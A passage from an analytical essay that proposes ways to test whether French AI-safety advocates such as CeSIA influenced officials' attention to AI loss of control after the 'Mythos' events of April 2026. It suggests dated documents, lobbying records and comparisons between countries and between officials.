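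Dated documents would help distinguish between these explanations. If INESIA's drafts or the SGDSN's briefing notes discussed loss of control before April 2026, Mythos was not the reason they included it, and a researcher could compare their wording with CeSIA's earlier submissions. France's public lobbying register could show which ministries the advocates reported contacting, and when. Officials could also say whom they called for an explanation in the week after the break-in at Hugging Face.

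A comparison with other countries would be more convincing, because Mythos, the break-ins and the laboratories' warnings reached every European government at about the same time, but few countries had an organisation like CeSIA. If, for example, the share of official AI documents mentioning loss of control rose from 5 to 25 per cent in France after April 2026, and from 5 to 20 per cent in a similar country without such an organisation, the shared events would account for about 15 points of the French increase. The other 5 points would be due to causes specific to France, but not all to the advocates, because France also held the presidencies of the G7 and the Security Council that year.

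Within France, researchers could compare officials who had worked with CeSIA, such as those at LNE, with colleagues of similar rank who had not. If the first group had raised loss of control before Mythos and the second only afterwards, the advocates would have a much stronger claim to have influenced officials. The defence council's papers would be the most revealing source, but they will probably stay secret for decades.
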